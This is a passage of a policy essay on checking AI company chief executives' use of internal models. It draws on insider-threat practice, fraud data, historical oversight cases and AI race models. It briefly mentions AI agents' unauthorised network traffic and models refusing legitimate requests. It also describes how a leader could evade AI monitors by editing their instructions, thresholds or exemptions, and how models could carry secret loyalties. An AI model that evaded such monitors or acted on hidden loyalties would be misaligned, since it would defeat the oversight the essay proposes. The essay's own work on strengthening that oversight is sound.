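Carnegie Mellon University's CERT researchers have collected more than 3,000 cases of harm by insiders. Drawing on them, Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), in *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, recommend 22 practices. NIST, the US standards agency, covers much of the same ground in its catalogue of security controls. A programme that followed both would work roughly like this:

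1. The company lists its most valuable assets and records who can use each one.
2. People get only the access their jobs require.
3. Nobody can complete a sensitive task alone.
4. Software logs what people do and flags unusual behaviour. Those who run the systems cannot alter the logs.
5. A small team reviews the alerts and investigates the serious ones in confidence, with lawyers checking its work.
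6. A named authority decides what to do about the person.

None of these steps exempts senior people. Gardner and colleagues count anyone who has or had authorised access to critical assets as an insider, which covers a chief executive as well as a contractor. But they define the threat as harm to the organisation. In the first section's example, the chief executive uses a model to weaken a regulator's investigation, which may benefit the company. Analysts looking only for harm to the company could read every log of that attack and not classify it as an insider threat.

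### Who decides on an alert about the chief executive?

Suppose monitoring software flags an account that has spent several nights using a helpful-only model to probe a government agency's computers. If the account belongs to an engineer, the procedure works well. The investigators quietly request the logs. Gardner and colleagues advise them to ask for more than they need, so that neither the suspect nor the record keeper learns who is under investigation. The lawyers review the findings, and the programme's manager takes them to an executive who can suspend the engineer.

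If an insider-threat programme flags the chief executive's account, the programme's manager, the general counsel who reviews the inquiry and the head of IT who holds the logs all report to the person under investigation. None of them can suspend the chief executive, and the usual process ends with them reporting their findings to the chief executive. They may also decide in good faith that the activity was authorised, since the chief executive is normally the person who gives authorisation.

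Gardner and colleagues recommend that insider-threat programmes report directly to the head of the organisation or a close deputy. They found that these programmes worked best because other departments cooperated and handed over their data, while programmes based in human resources or IT tended to focus too much on that department's speciality. The advice is sensible for most cases, but it leaves the programme without anyone who can act on a case against the chief executive.

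Keeping the ordinary reporting line but having the company's software also send every alert about a top executive straight to a committee of independent directors would fix much of this. If three of a year's 1,000 alerts concerned top executives, the directors would have only three more alerts to read. The software should send these alerts automatically, because an analyst who had to choose to go over the chief executive's head would be risking their career.

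American defence contractors have a similar problem. The Pentagon agency that oversees their security requires each contractor to appoint an employee to run its insider-threat programme (DCSA 2026), and that employee has a boss inside the company. The one outside check is the security clearance that the contractor's top manager must hold, which the government can revoke without the company's consent. But the clearance protects government secrets, not a company's own AI models.

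Leaders also get exceptions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a revised guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*). SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that CISA's acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception. SecureWorld treats this as an everyday risk rather than malice, but it shows that an official exception can expose sensitive material without anyone breaking a rule.

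### Management override

Financial auditors use the term "management override" for a version of this problem, in which a senior executive uses rank to set aside a control that binds everyone else. The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to treat it as a significant risk at every company, however honest the managers seem. A fraud specialist explains in ASIS International's *Analyzing the Occupational Fraud Problem* that executives can alter the figures themselves or direct someone else to do it.

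Auditors can't assume that a control that works on staff also works on the people who give staff their orders. They have to look directly for signs that management has overridden controls, by testing entries in the accounts, checking management's estimates for bias, and asking whether unusual transactions had a real business purpose.

WorldCom, an American telephone company, illustrates both the problem and a way around it. In 2001 and early 2002, its finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Some accountants objected but made the entries anyway. Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, reported to Sullivan on most matters. When her team began examining the entries in June 2002, he asked her to delay the work. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead, and the board dismissed Sullivan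 within two weeks.

Cooper needed someone other than Sullivan to report to, and directors willing to act on what she told them, but she didn't need the power to overrule him.

### What fraud figures show about rank

Some of the best figures on misconduct by top executives come from accounting fraud cases. Beasley, Carcello and colleagues (2010), in *Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, studied 347 American companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused of such fraud between 1998 and 2007. The SEC accused the chief executive in 72% of the cases, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of them in 89%. It must therefore have accused both in about 48%, even though a finance chief is supposed to be a check on the chief executive.

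The figures overstate top executives' share of all fraud, because chief executives and finance chiefs are responsible for the published accounts. The figures also count allegations rather than convictions. Within two years of the SEC ending its investigations, about 20% of these executives had been indicted and just over 10% had been convicted.

Beasley and colleagues also compared the boards of these companies with those of similar companies that the SEC had not accused. They found few differences, and some were the opposite of what one might expect. A board's formal make-up is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will catch wrongdoing by its executives.

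*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers a wider range of fraud by people against their own employers. It analyses 2,402 cases that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| Rank of the main culprit | Share of cases | Median loss | Median time before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $50,000 | 8 months |
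| Manager | 41% | $125,000 | 14 months |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $475,000 | 23 months |

If every case cost the median for its rank, owners and executives would account for about half of the losses from only a sixth of the cases. The pattern was similar in ACFE's 2024 report, where their median loss was $500,000, according to ASIS International's *Beyond Bankman-Fried*. Executives control more money, so their frauds would probably cost more even if every control applied to them. The extra 15 months it takes to catch them is better evidence that people watch them less closely or are slower to speak up.

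ACFE found that investigators named override of controls as the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every rank, so contrary to the usual account, it was no more typical of executives than of junior staff. The most common weakness at every rank was a lack of controls. Executives may seldom need to override a control because nobody has built one that applies to them. Investigators did blame a poor example from the top more often in executives' cases, naming it as the main weakness in a fifth of them.

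Two-person authorisation offers little protection if one approver can recruit the other, and a chief executive can offer an accomplice more than most people can. Almost half of the fraud cases involved two or more culprits, and these had a median loss of $224,000, compared with $55,000 for people who acted alone. But accomplices and bystanders can also reveal a fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees.

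### The customer FTX exempted

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, let customers trade with borrowed money. If a customer's losses grew too large, FTX's software automatically sold their holdings to protect everyone else. According to testimony at the trial of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, his colleagues had exempted only his trading firm, Alameda Research, from these automatic sales. Alameda took billions of dollars of other customers' money, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023.

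Testing the control on an ordinary account would not have exposed this, because the rule applied to those accounts. An auditor would have learned more by asking for a list of the exempt accounts. An AI company's auditor could likewise ask which accounts can use a model without logging, who exempted them, and who has reviewed the exemptions since.

The auditor should also get the list from the system rather than from someone's memory. At FTX, the people who knew about the exemption included members of the founder's inner circle, some of whom later pleaded guilty to fraud.

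### What has reached executives elsewhere

After the frauds at WorldCom and the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act generally requires a listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense, and must have a way for employees to send it anonymous complaints about the accounts.

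Controlled companies must follow these rules too, so Meta needs such a committee, and Anthropic has needed one since it listed its shares in November 2026. A founder with enough votes might still replace the committee's members. But the committee already has its own money and advisers, which makes it a natural place to send alerts about executives. It may need permanent staff to interpret them. The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies to have an internal audit function, whereas Nasdaq, where Meta and Anthropic now trade, proposed such a rule in 2013 and withdrew it.

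The Act also makes the chief executive and finance chief certify the accounts personally. Anyone who wilfully certifies false accounts can face up to 20 years in prison. The evidence that this changes behaviour is mixed:

- Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge, won an acquittal in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.
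- Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues studied a similar certification order that the SEC issued in the summer of 2002, and found that investors barely reacted when executives signed.
- Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that companies manipulated their accounting less after the Act, but did more to flatter their results through business decisions, such as cutting research.

Beasley and colleagues had too few cases from after 2002 to judge whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had reduced fraud. Other reforms and the shock of the scandals came at the same time, so the effect of requiring executives' signatures is hard to isolate. The same doubt applies to the yearly certification of executives' logs that New York could require.

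There is better evidence for a less famous part of the Act, which from August 2002 required executives to report stock option grants within two business days. Before then, they had weeks or months to report a grant, and some used that time to backdate their options, which means picking a past date when the share price was low and pretending the company had granted the options then. Randall Heron and Erik Lie found that the suspicious pattern in share prices around grants became much weaker after the change. It vanished for grants reported within a day and persisted for those reported late.

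This rule took away the time people needed to rewrite the record, so it didn't depend on catching anyone or proving intent. An AI company could do the same by immediately copying the log of each executive's session to somewhere the executives cannot access.

### Who stands outside the nuclear two-person rule?

The American armed forces don't let anyone be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the work well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Officers in charge of land-based missiles must also act together to launch one. The military has kept these rules for decades, so two-person authorisation is evidently practical even for an organisation that may have to act quickly.

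Insider-threat programmes do not cover the US president. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. Officers check that the order really came from the president, and they can refuse one that is plainly illegal, but they cannot refuse one just because they think it is unwise.

In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him. The next year, as the Watergate scandal threatened Richard Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House, although Schlesinger had no legal power to veto one.

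The exception exists because a president might have only minutes to respond to an attack. A chief executive rarely has as good a reason to use a model without logs. Yet the two-person rule that Anthropic announced for its model weights could easily have the same gap, because the company did not say whether the rule applies to its chief executive.

### Do AI companies count their leaders as insiders?

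AI companies' published policies mention insiders but do not single out leaders. OpenAI writes, in a passage quoted by Delaney and colleagues, that its safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Taken literally, that includes its chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that "sophisticated insiders" were out of scope for ASL-3, one of its security standards, because stopping them would take more investment than it had yet made. It may well have had foreign spies in mind, but few spies would have as much authority over security staff as the chief executive does.

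Delaney and colleagues' template for reporting to regulators also treats insiders as employees or contractors, without distinguishing executives. They want companies to describe background checks on new hires and count the people who can use helpful-only models. But a founder may never have been through a hiring check, and a total of 40 users doesn't show whether the chief executive is one of them.

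Information about a company's insider-threat defences would go to regulators confidentially, so that a malicious insider can't use it to get round them. That makes sense for most insiders, but the chief executive can presumably read the report before the company sends it.

Charnock and colleagues come closer by proposing that companies disclose how senior the users of internal models are, but this is not among the four disclosures they prioritise. They also warn that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports. Inspection is possible, though, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in 2026 to assess the risks of internal use.

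The simplest control is to take away access that leaders don't need. Stix and colleagues propose tiers of access based on necessity. Running a company seldom requires personal use of a model without safeguards, so removing the chief executive's access would disrupt almost nothing. The chief executive could still tell an engineer to run the model, but then at least one other person would know about it.

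*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* is the fullest proposal for checking such limits. It favours a chief audit executive inside the company who reports to the board and brings in outside specialists for technical work. The auditors could examine the models, surrounding systems such as access controls and logs, and how the company makes decisions, including who can override a control.

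Audits of decision-making are the cheapest control and slow the company down least, but on their own they can give false comfort. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had documented procedures for handling security risks before its 2017 data breach, but it had failed to fix a known flaw. Auditors at an AI company would therefore have to read the policy that requires executives' sessions to be logged and check that the logs include them.

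They would also need to work quickly. The paper suggests unscheduled reviews that take six to eight weeks, for instance after a company deploys a model without the required safety approval. A leader could finish misusing a model long before such a review ended. Continuous auditing, which the paper also discusses, would be better for monitoring executives' access because software can flag a missing log within minutes.

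The head of audit would still be in Cooper's position if the chief executive controlled their pay or could dismiss them, so the board should control both pay and dismissal. The board could also arrange a test in which the chief executive asks staff, without warning, for an unlogged copy of a model, and the head of audit records whether anyone refuses.

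## Do security and speed favour a small group with few checks?

An auditor who reads a chief executive's logs might leak their contents, and waiting for an approver slows work down. Companies can cite both problems as reasons to let only a few trusted people use their best models, without oversight. Both objections are partly right, but they apply to some checks far more than others.

### The case for a narrow circle

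AI companies have secrets worth stealing. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it and can strip out its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that research secrets have been stolen from at least two frontier AI companies, and considers further undisclosed cases likely. Each extra person with access to the weights or research plans could be a spy or careless. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper on government AI safety institutes, makes the same point about sharing information between organisations.

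Outside reviewers also bring risks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. In an extreme case, they might misuse the model.

OpenAI responded to such worries with "information tenting", which lets employees see only the projects they have clearance for. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, staff developing the company's o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that the system walled off even senior staff from one another, frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. So an AI company will give up some speed and restrict senior people when it takes a danger seriously.

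The security argument for limiting access also applies to the chief executive, who rarely needs to handle the model weights. An account that opens everything is a more attractive target for a spy than one that opens a single project. A company can limit access for security reasons and still give someone the power to refuse requests from the people who keep it.

Automated research could shrink the group anyway, leaving only senior leaders with access to the best models, as Davidson and colleagues point out. If security were the only concern, it would be hard to object to this restriction.

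### How large should the circle be?

In a simple model, each person who knows a company's secrets has a 1% chance of leaking them in any year and a 20% chance of reporting misuse they see. If everyone in a group of N people acts independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, and the chance that nobody reports the misuse is 0.8ᴺ.

| People in the group | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that nobody reports misuse |
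|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 20 | 18% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | Less than 0.01% |

Growing from 20 people to 50 more than doubles the risk of a leak and adds almost no protection against misuse, so security is a good reason to stay at 20. The choice between five and 20 is harder. The 15 extra people add 13 percentage points of leak risk every year, but their willingness to speak up matters only if the leader misuses the model. If the chance of that is 2% a year, they cut the yearly chance of unreported misuse by about 0.6 points. They would be worth including only if unreported misuse were at least 21 times as bad as a leak. It might be that bad, but letting more people into a secret is an inefficient way to find someone who will object.

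It may also work less well than the table suggests. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated how often insiders expose wrongdoing, using three American scandals: the PRISM internet surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the FBI's flawed forensic tests. The estimates range from about 4 to 250 in a million per person per year. Even at the higher rate, a group of 20 would have about a 0.5% chance of exposing wrongdoing in a year.

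Grimes deliberately kept these figures low, for instance by assuming that all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) knew about PRISM. The figures also measure public exposure, which is much rarer than an objection at work. At the FBI, the scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, but they ignored him because they could do so without consequences.

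### A group that one leader picked

The members of a group are doubtfully independent of one another when the same leader chose them all. They may all admire the leader, and their shares would all lose value in the same scandal. Each can also take the others' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

If the example also includes a 30% chance that the leader has picked only people who would never report anything, the chance that nobody in a group of 20 speaks up rises from 1% to 31%. Adding 80 more people chosen the same way lowers that chance only to 30%, but adding one person chosen by the board, with a 50% chance of reporting misuse, lowers it to 15%.

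Loyalty does less to prevent leaks than to keep people quiet about their leader, because a loyal colleague can still lose a laptop or fall for a fake login page. A hand-picked group may therefore still lose its secrets to a spy.

### Approving without knowing the secret

The board's approver doesn't have to learn the company's research secrets. In the first section's example, the approver needs to know who wants the model, whose computers it will probe, and whether the logs will stay on, none of which reveals how the company trained the model. A spy who recruited the approver would get a useful list of requests, but not the model's weights.

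Reading logs is riskier, because a researcher's session may contain the secrets themselves. A reviewer could start with the user's name, the time, the model and its safeguards, and open the full text only if something looked wrong, using a machine that doesn't allow copying.

Companies can also let people use a model without giving them the ability to steal it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists protections that Anthropic has described, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. A model's weights fill very large files, so such a limit makes them harder to steal, even for someone who uses the model every day.

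Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a general rule that a record's contents may be kept secret, but never its existence. A supervisor who does not report to the chief executive would read the full record of each important decision and could halt certain actions on a short list. The public would learn who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a partial example of this separation. Over 11 weeks, a small team from METR studied internal data on how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and publish its main conclusions.

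METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". So a few extra readers corrected the public record without disclosing the research, though the public has to take much of their reasoning on trust.

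### Oversight of secret government programmes

The United States has long let outsiders check secret work. The agencies' own inspectors general and small committees of Congress examine "compartmented" programmes, which are off limits even to most people with a top-secret clearance.

Inspectors general can be tough on their agencies. In 2004 the CIA's inspector general completed a secret review that found some interrogators had used methods the Justice Department had not approved. But the agency's leaders could make the inspector general's job harder. In 2007 its director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's work.

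Oversight failed more clearly with the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans, which began in October 2001. The White House told only a few members of Congress, and the NSA's own inspector general did not learn of the programme until August 2002. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of those members, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. The surveillance continued, and most Americans first heard of it from The New York Times in December 2005. An approver at an AI company needs the power to refuse, which Rockefeller lacked, but not the secret information he was given.

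An organisation's staff can also target the people who oversee it. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five agency employees had improperly gained access to computer files belonging to Senate staff who were investigating the interrogation programme. A panel appointed by the CIA's director then cleared the five. An AI company's reviewer would be wise to keep their notes where the company's staff and models cannot search them. The reviewer would also need expert help and a right to information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill.

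### What a delay costs

A separate objection is that checks slow work down, which matters most when they take long relative to the work and much of the work needs them. If a piece of work takes time T and then waits for a check of length d, the share of total time lost is d/(T + d). If only a fraction f of such pieces needs checking, the average wait falls to fd and the share lost falls to fd/(T + fd).

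A check might take four hours, mostly because the approver is busy or asleep. AI agents work around the clock, so a weekly cycle has 168 working hours.

| Length of work cycle | Time lost if every cycle needs a check | Time lost if 1% of cycles need one |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 2.3% | 0.02% |
| One hour | 80% | 3.8% |

A company could reasonably refuse to lose 80% of its time, but it would barely notice losing 0.02%. These figures assume that no other work happens during the wait, so an agent that can switch to another task loses less.

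Approvals also take people's time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 AI agents were doing its research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. If each agent needed one approval an hour and each approval took five minutes, Anthropic would need 2,500 people approving requests day and night, or 25 if they checked only 1% of the requests.

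### Why faster research makes waiting costlier

AI is shortening work cycles. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

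Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. Since growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, methods must be improving perhaps two to three times faster. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of each, so labour must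 have sped up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, which raises Cotra's rough guess to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company with faster researchers would also buy them more computing power for experiments. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the square-root model, improving methods 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much labour if computing power stays the same, but about 3.1 times as much if it doubles.

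The faster research goes, the larger the share of time lost to human delays. A stage of research that takes ten days and then waits one day for approval loses 9% of its time. If the work goes three times as fast and approval still takes a day, the loss is 23%, and at ten times the speed it is 50%. Pistillo and colleagues describe the resulting pressure to remove people from the process. They quote Anthropic's finding that sessions with its Claude models are about 80% "idly waiting for human input", which means waiting about four times as long as working. Much of that wait is probably for people to give their next instruction, rather than for safety checks.

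Faster research also makes delays in checking more dangerous. In 2026, OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents' unauthorised traffic meant. If research moved twice as fast, two months would bring as much progress as four months did before. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, so that outsiders can see when checking is falling behind.

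### Which controls are cheap?

The most important controls on a leader cause little delay. Software can log a session while the work goes on. A rule that the model follows adds no delay either, although it hinders work whenever the model refuses a legitimate request. A chief executive's request for an unlogged copy of the model could wait a week for an answer without holding up anyone's research.

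Controls slow a company most when they require approval for routine work. Checking some rare decisions also causes long delays, because a lot of work waits on them. If a company spends 13 weeks training each new model and then stops all work for a week while reviewers examine it, it loses 7% of its time. It could avoid most of that loss by working with the previous model during the review.

A chief executive who rejects a control as too slow should be able to name the work it would delay. Most controls on executives' own access would not delay any work.

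### Who controls an automated reviewer?

AI reviewers could make even routine checks quick. One that takes five seconds to check an hour's work adds about 0.1% to the time. It can also read secret material without leaking it to someone at a rival company, which answers part of the security objection.

Companies already rely heavily on AI reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people see them. Whoever sets that filter has much influence over whether a person sees a flag on the chief executive's session.

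Automated review avoids most of the delay that checks cause, but it doesn't remove the leader's power over the reviewer. A chief executive who can edit the monitor's instructions, raise its threshold for flagging activity or exempt an account can avoid review without bribing anyone. If the same company trains the monitor and the models it watches, a secret loyalty could end up in both.

Human approval is still practical for changes to the monitor, because a company makes them far less often than its agents act. Someone the chief executive cannot dismiss could approve every change to the monitor's instructions, filters and exemptions. Even if each approval took a day, the agents could keep working under the old settings in the meantime.

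The same person could keep an older model as a second monitor for executives' sessions, with a fingerprint of its weights on file. It would miss some things a newer model would catch, but a matching fingerprint would show that nobody had retrained it to overlook a recent plan.

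## Does racing against rivals justify leaving leaders unconstrained?

A delay that hardly matters in an ordinary year can look dangerous to a company in a race. According to the race argument, controls on leaders slow a company and so hand the lead to a worse rival. Its steps are:

1. The company or country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. Our rivals would use that advantage worse than we would.
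3. Controls on our leaders would slow us down.
4. The delay could change who wins.
5. The controls should therefore wait until the race is over.

Many people hold parts of this argument. Stix and colleagues think automated research creates a "winner takes all" dynamic, because the companies furthest ahead are best able to extend their lead. Anthropic maintains that democracies must lead in AI because an authoritarian lead would bring automated repression. Chhabra (2025), who leads the company's national security policy, made a similar case to the US Senate. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk and wanted American companies to build as fast as they could. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei warned that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist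 Party will pull ahead.

These arguments are all about the pace of AI development. No head of a leading AI company appears to have argued in public that the race is a reason to leave chief executives unchecked. Davidson and colleagues predict that leaders will cite productivity when they ask for unmonitored access. Amodei accepts much of the argument about China but still lists AI companies themselves as a danger. A leader might argue privately to a board that the race justifies leaving chief executives unchecked, and the board might find this persuasive.

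### A race in which both companies skimp

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) how a race can make companies less careful than any of them would like. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their model. Each company has a capability, c, which is how fast it could develop the technology without precautions. It chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. The company with the highest score, c − s, wins. A disaster leaves every company with nothing.

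Suppose company A has a capability of 0.7 and company B has 0.5. Each values winning safely at 100 and a safe win by the other at 50. If both choose full safety, A wins, which is worth 50 to B. But B could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.8, and that win would be worth almost 80 to it. A would then cut its own safety slightly to retake the lead, and B would cut again.

The cuts stop when A's safety is about 0.4 and B's is 0.2. B gains nothing by going lower, because winning with a 20% chance of avoiding disaster is worth 20 to B, the same as losing to A, which gives B a 40% chance of getting 50. A wins narrowly, with a 60% chance of disaster. The race is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, so both would have preferred that neither cut safety at all.

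The result depends heavily on how much each company dreads losing to the other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this enmity and measure it as the share of the prize that a company thinks it loses if the other wins. In this two-company case, A's safety equals its lead in capability (0.2) divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Value of the other company's safe win | A's safety | Chance of disaster |
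|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 75 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 80 or more | 1 | 0% |

A larger lead also makes the race safer, because the company in front can afford more caution before the other catches up.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion with a different model, in which companies race no matter how large the potential catastrophe is. Holding back does little to protect a company if a rival's disaster would hurt it just as badly.

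### When the control limits the leader

These models are about precautions that slow a company down. *To regulate or not* (2019) explicitly assumes that precautions reduce a developer's payoff and hold its speed at 1, while unsafe developers move faster. Without that difference in speed, a company wouldn't get ahead by being unsafe. Logging the chief executive's sessions hardly affects the speed of research, so a company that skips the log gains almost no advantage in the race.

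Misuse by a leader also differs from the disaster in the model, which hurts everyone, including whoever causes it. If B dropped out, A would choose full safety because it would have no rival left to beat. But a chief executive who wants to use an AI model without supervision would still want to if every rival disappeared. The race can therefore explain why companies hurry their testing much better than it can explain why nobody supervises their leaders.

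### How much delay would change the winner?

Suppose a company is racing an evenly matched rival and could finish anywhere from 180 days ahead to 180 days behind, with every gap equally likely. Suppose also that a control on its leader would cut the chance of the leader misusing the technology after a win from 4% to 2%. The company wins about half the time, so the control prevents misuse in about 1% of cases. It also delays the company, and the rival sometimes wins as a result.

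| Control | Delay | Chance that it changes the winner | Worth having unless the rival's victory is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, and a second approver for rare requests | 2 hours | 0.02% | 43 times as bad as the leader's misuse |
| A review that stops all work for a week | 7 days | 1.9% | half as bad |
| A review that stops all work for a month | 30 days | 8.3% | an eighth as bad |

A company would lose about two hours a year if one in a hundred of its weekly research cycles waited four hours for approval. The percentages are invented, but the gap between the first row and the others is so large that different guesses would seldom close it. Racing against rivals is therefore a serious argument against a month-long review, but a very weak one against keeping a log.

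A defender of the argument could reply that controls can do harm beyond causing delays. A refused request can turn into a fight over who runs the company, and OpenAI came close to losing almost all its staff in such a fight in 2023. A company whose board dismissed its chief executive in the last months of a close race might well lose. This is a fair point about dismissal, and a reason to rely on milder controls where they would be enough. But refusing a leader an unlogged copy of a model need not start a fight, because the leader can accept the refusal.

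### Is the rival really worse?

The claim that a rival would be worse is weak when both companies are American. In 2017 Elon Musk feared what Demis Hassabis would do with artificial general intelligence, while Musk's co-founders feared what Musk would do with it. Every leader can believe the others would be worse, but they cannot all be right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow, and argues that people should stop entrusting him with so much power. A reader can agree with Karpf without doubting Amodei's sincerity.

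The claim is much more plausible when the rival is an authoritarian government. China's rulers face no competitive elections or independent courts, and they could immediately use a decisive lead in AI for repression. Even an American chief executive with bad intentions would have to deal with judges, reporters and a government that controls an army. If one of the two must win, most people in democracies would reasonably prefer the American company.

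But that preference rests largely on the existence of people who can stop the person in charge. Each check a company removes to win makes its victory less worth having. A decisive lead would also weaken outside checks, since the leader could use the same AI against judges and reporters. So the more decisive the lead, the more it matters who inside the winning company can refuse its chief executive. If the lead is not decisive, a company can accept losing a little of it. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writes of a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, which suggests he doesn't expect one company to leave the rest far behind.

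The hardest case for supporters of controls is a foreign government that accepts no limits and is only days behind. They would then have to admit that any control causing a delay of weeks could be a mistake. That does not seem to be the situation in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions, and that there are other ways to restrain China. Chhabra's main point to the Senate was about one of these, limiting China's access to advanced chips.

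Some controls on leaders would also help protect a company against a foreign government. A spy who blackmails a chief executive can make that person do anything they have the power to do alone, so requiring a second approver protects the company's lead.

### Would visible limits make others less afraid?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the standard case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. It objects that the gains from racing are probably smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

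Limits on leaders might make the race less dangerous. In the two-company example, the chance of disaster fell from 60% to 20% when each company valued the other's safe win at 75 instead of 50. Company B would have less to fear from losing if company A's chief executive could not use the winning system against it. A government that trusted a company's internal checks would also have less reason to seize its models.

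The limits would have this effect only if B had reason to believe they worked. A would gain from announcing limits that didn't work, so B would want to see someone test them.

China's government would have even less reason to feel reassured. A rule that stops Sam Altman from misusing a model would not stop the United States from using it against China. When the American companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, China reportedly dismissed the idea as a "Cold War tactic" (TechRadar, *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*). Limits on company leaders could plausibly reassure other American companies and perhaps the US government, but probably not China's.

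Agreements between governments might do more. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 agreement by Washington and Moscow to open missile sites to each other's inspectors. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a start, though far short of inspection.

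### Waiting until the race is over

If a company postpones controls on its chief executive until it has won the race, it will need the chief executive's consent to impose them. During the race, the chief executive depends on investors for money, researchers for ideas and suppliers for chips, and any of them could ask for controls in return. If winning brings a decisive advantage, the chief executive may no longer need any of them.

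The best answer is to agree on the controls now and have them start later. For example, a company's charter could require a second person to approve executives' use of internal models once those models can do most AI research without people. This is a sensible compromise for a control that would slow the work a lot.

If a charter clause delays the log until the models reach a certain point, somebody other than the chief executive would have to decide when they had reached it, and a leader in a close race could always claim that they had not. The models might also have acquired a secret loyalty by then, because a leader could most easily arrange one in the period before the log begins. The delay would save the company only about two hours a year, which does not justify leaving the most dangerous period uncovered.

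### The calls for a slower pace in September 2026

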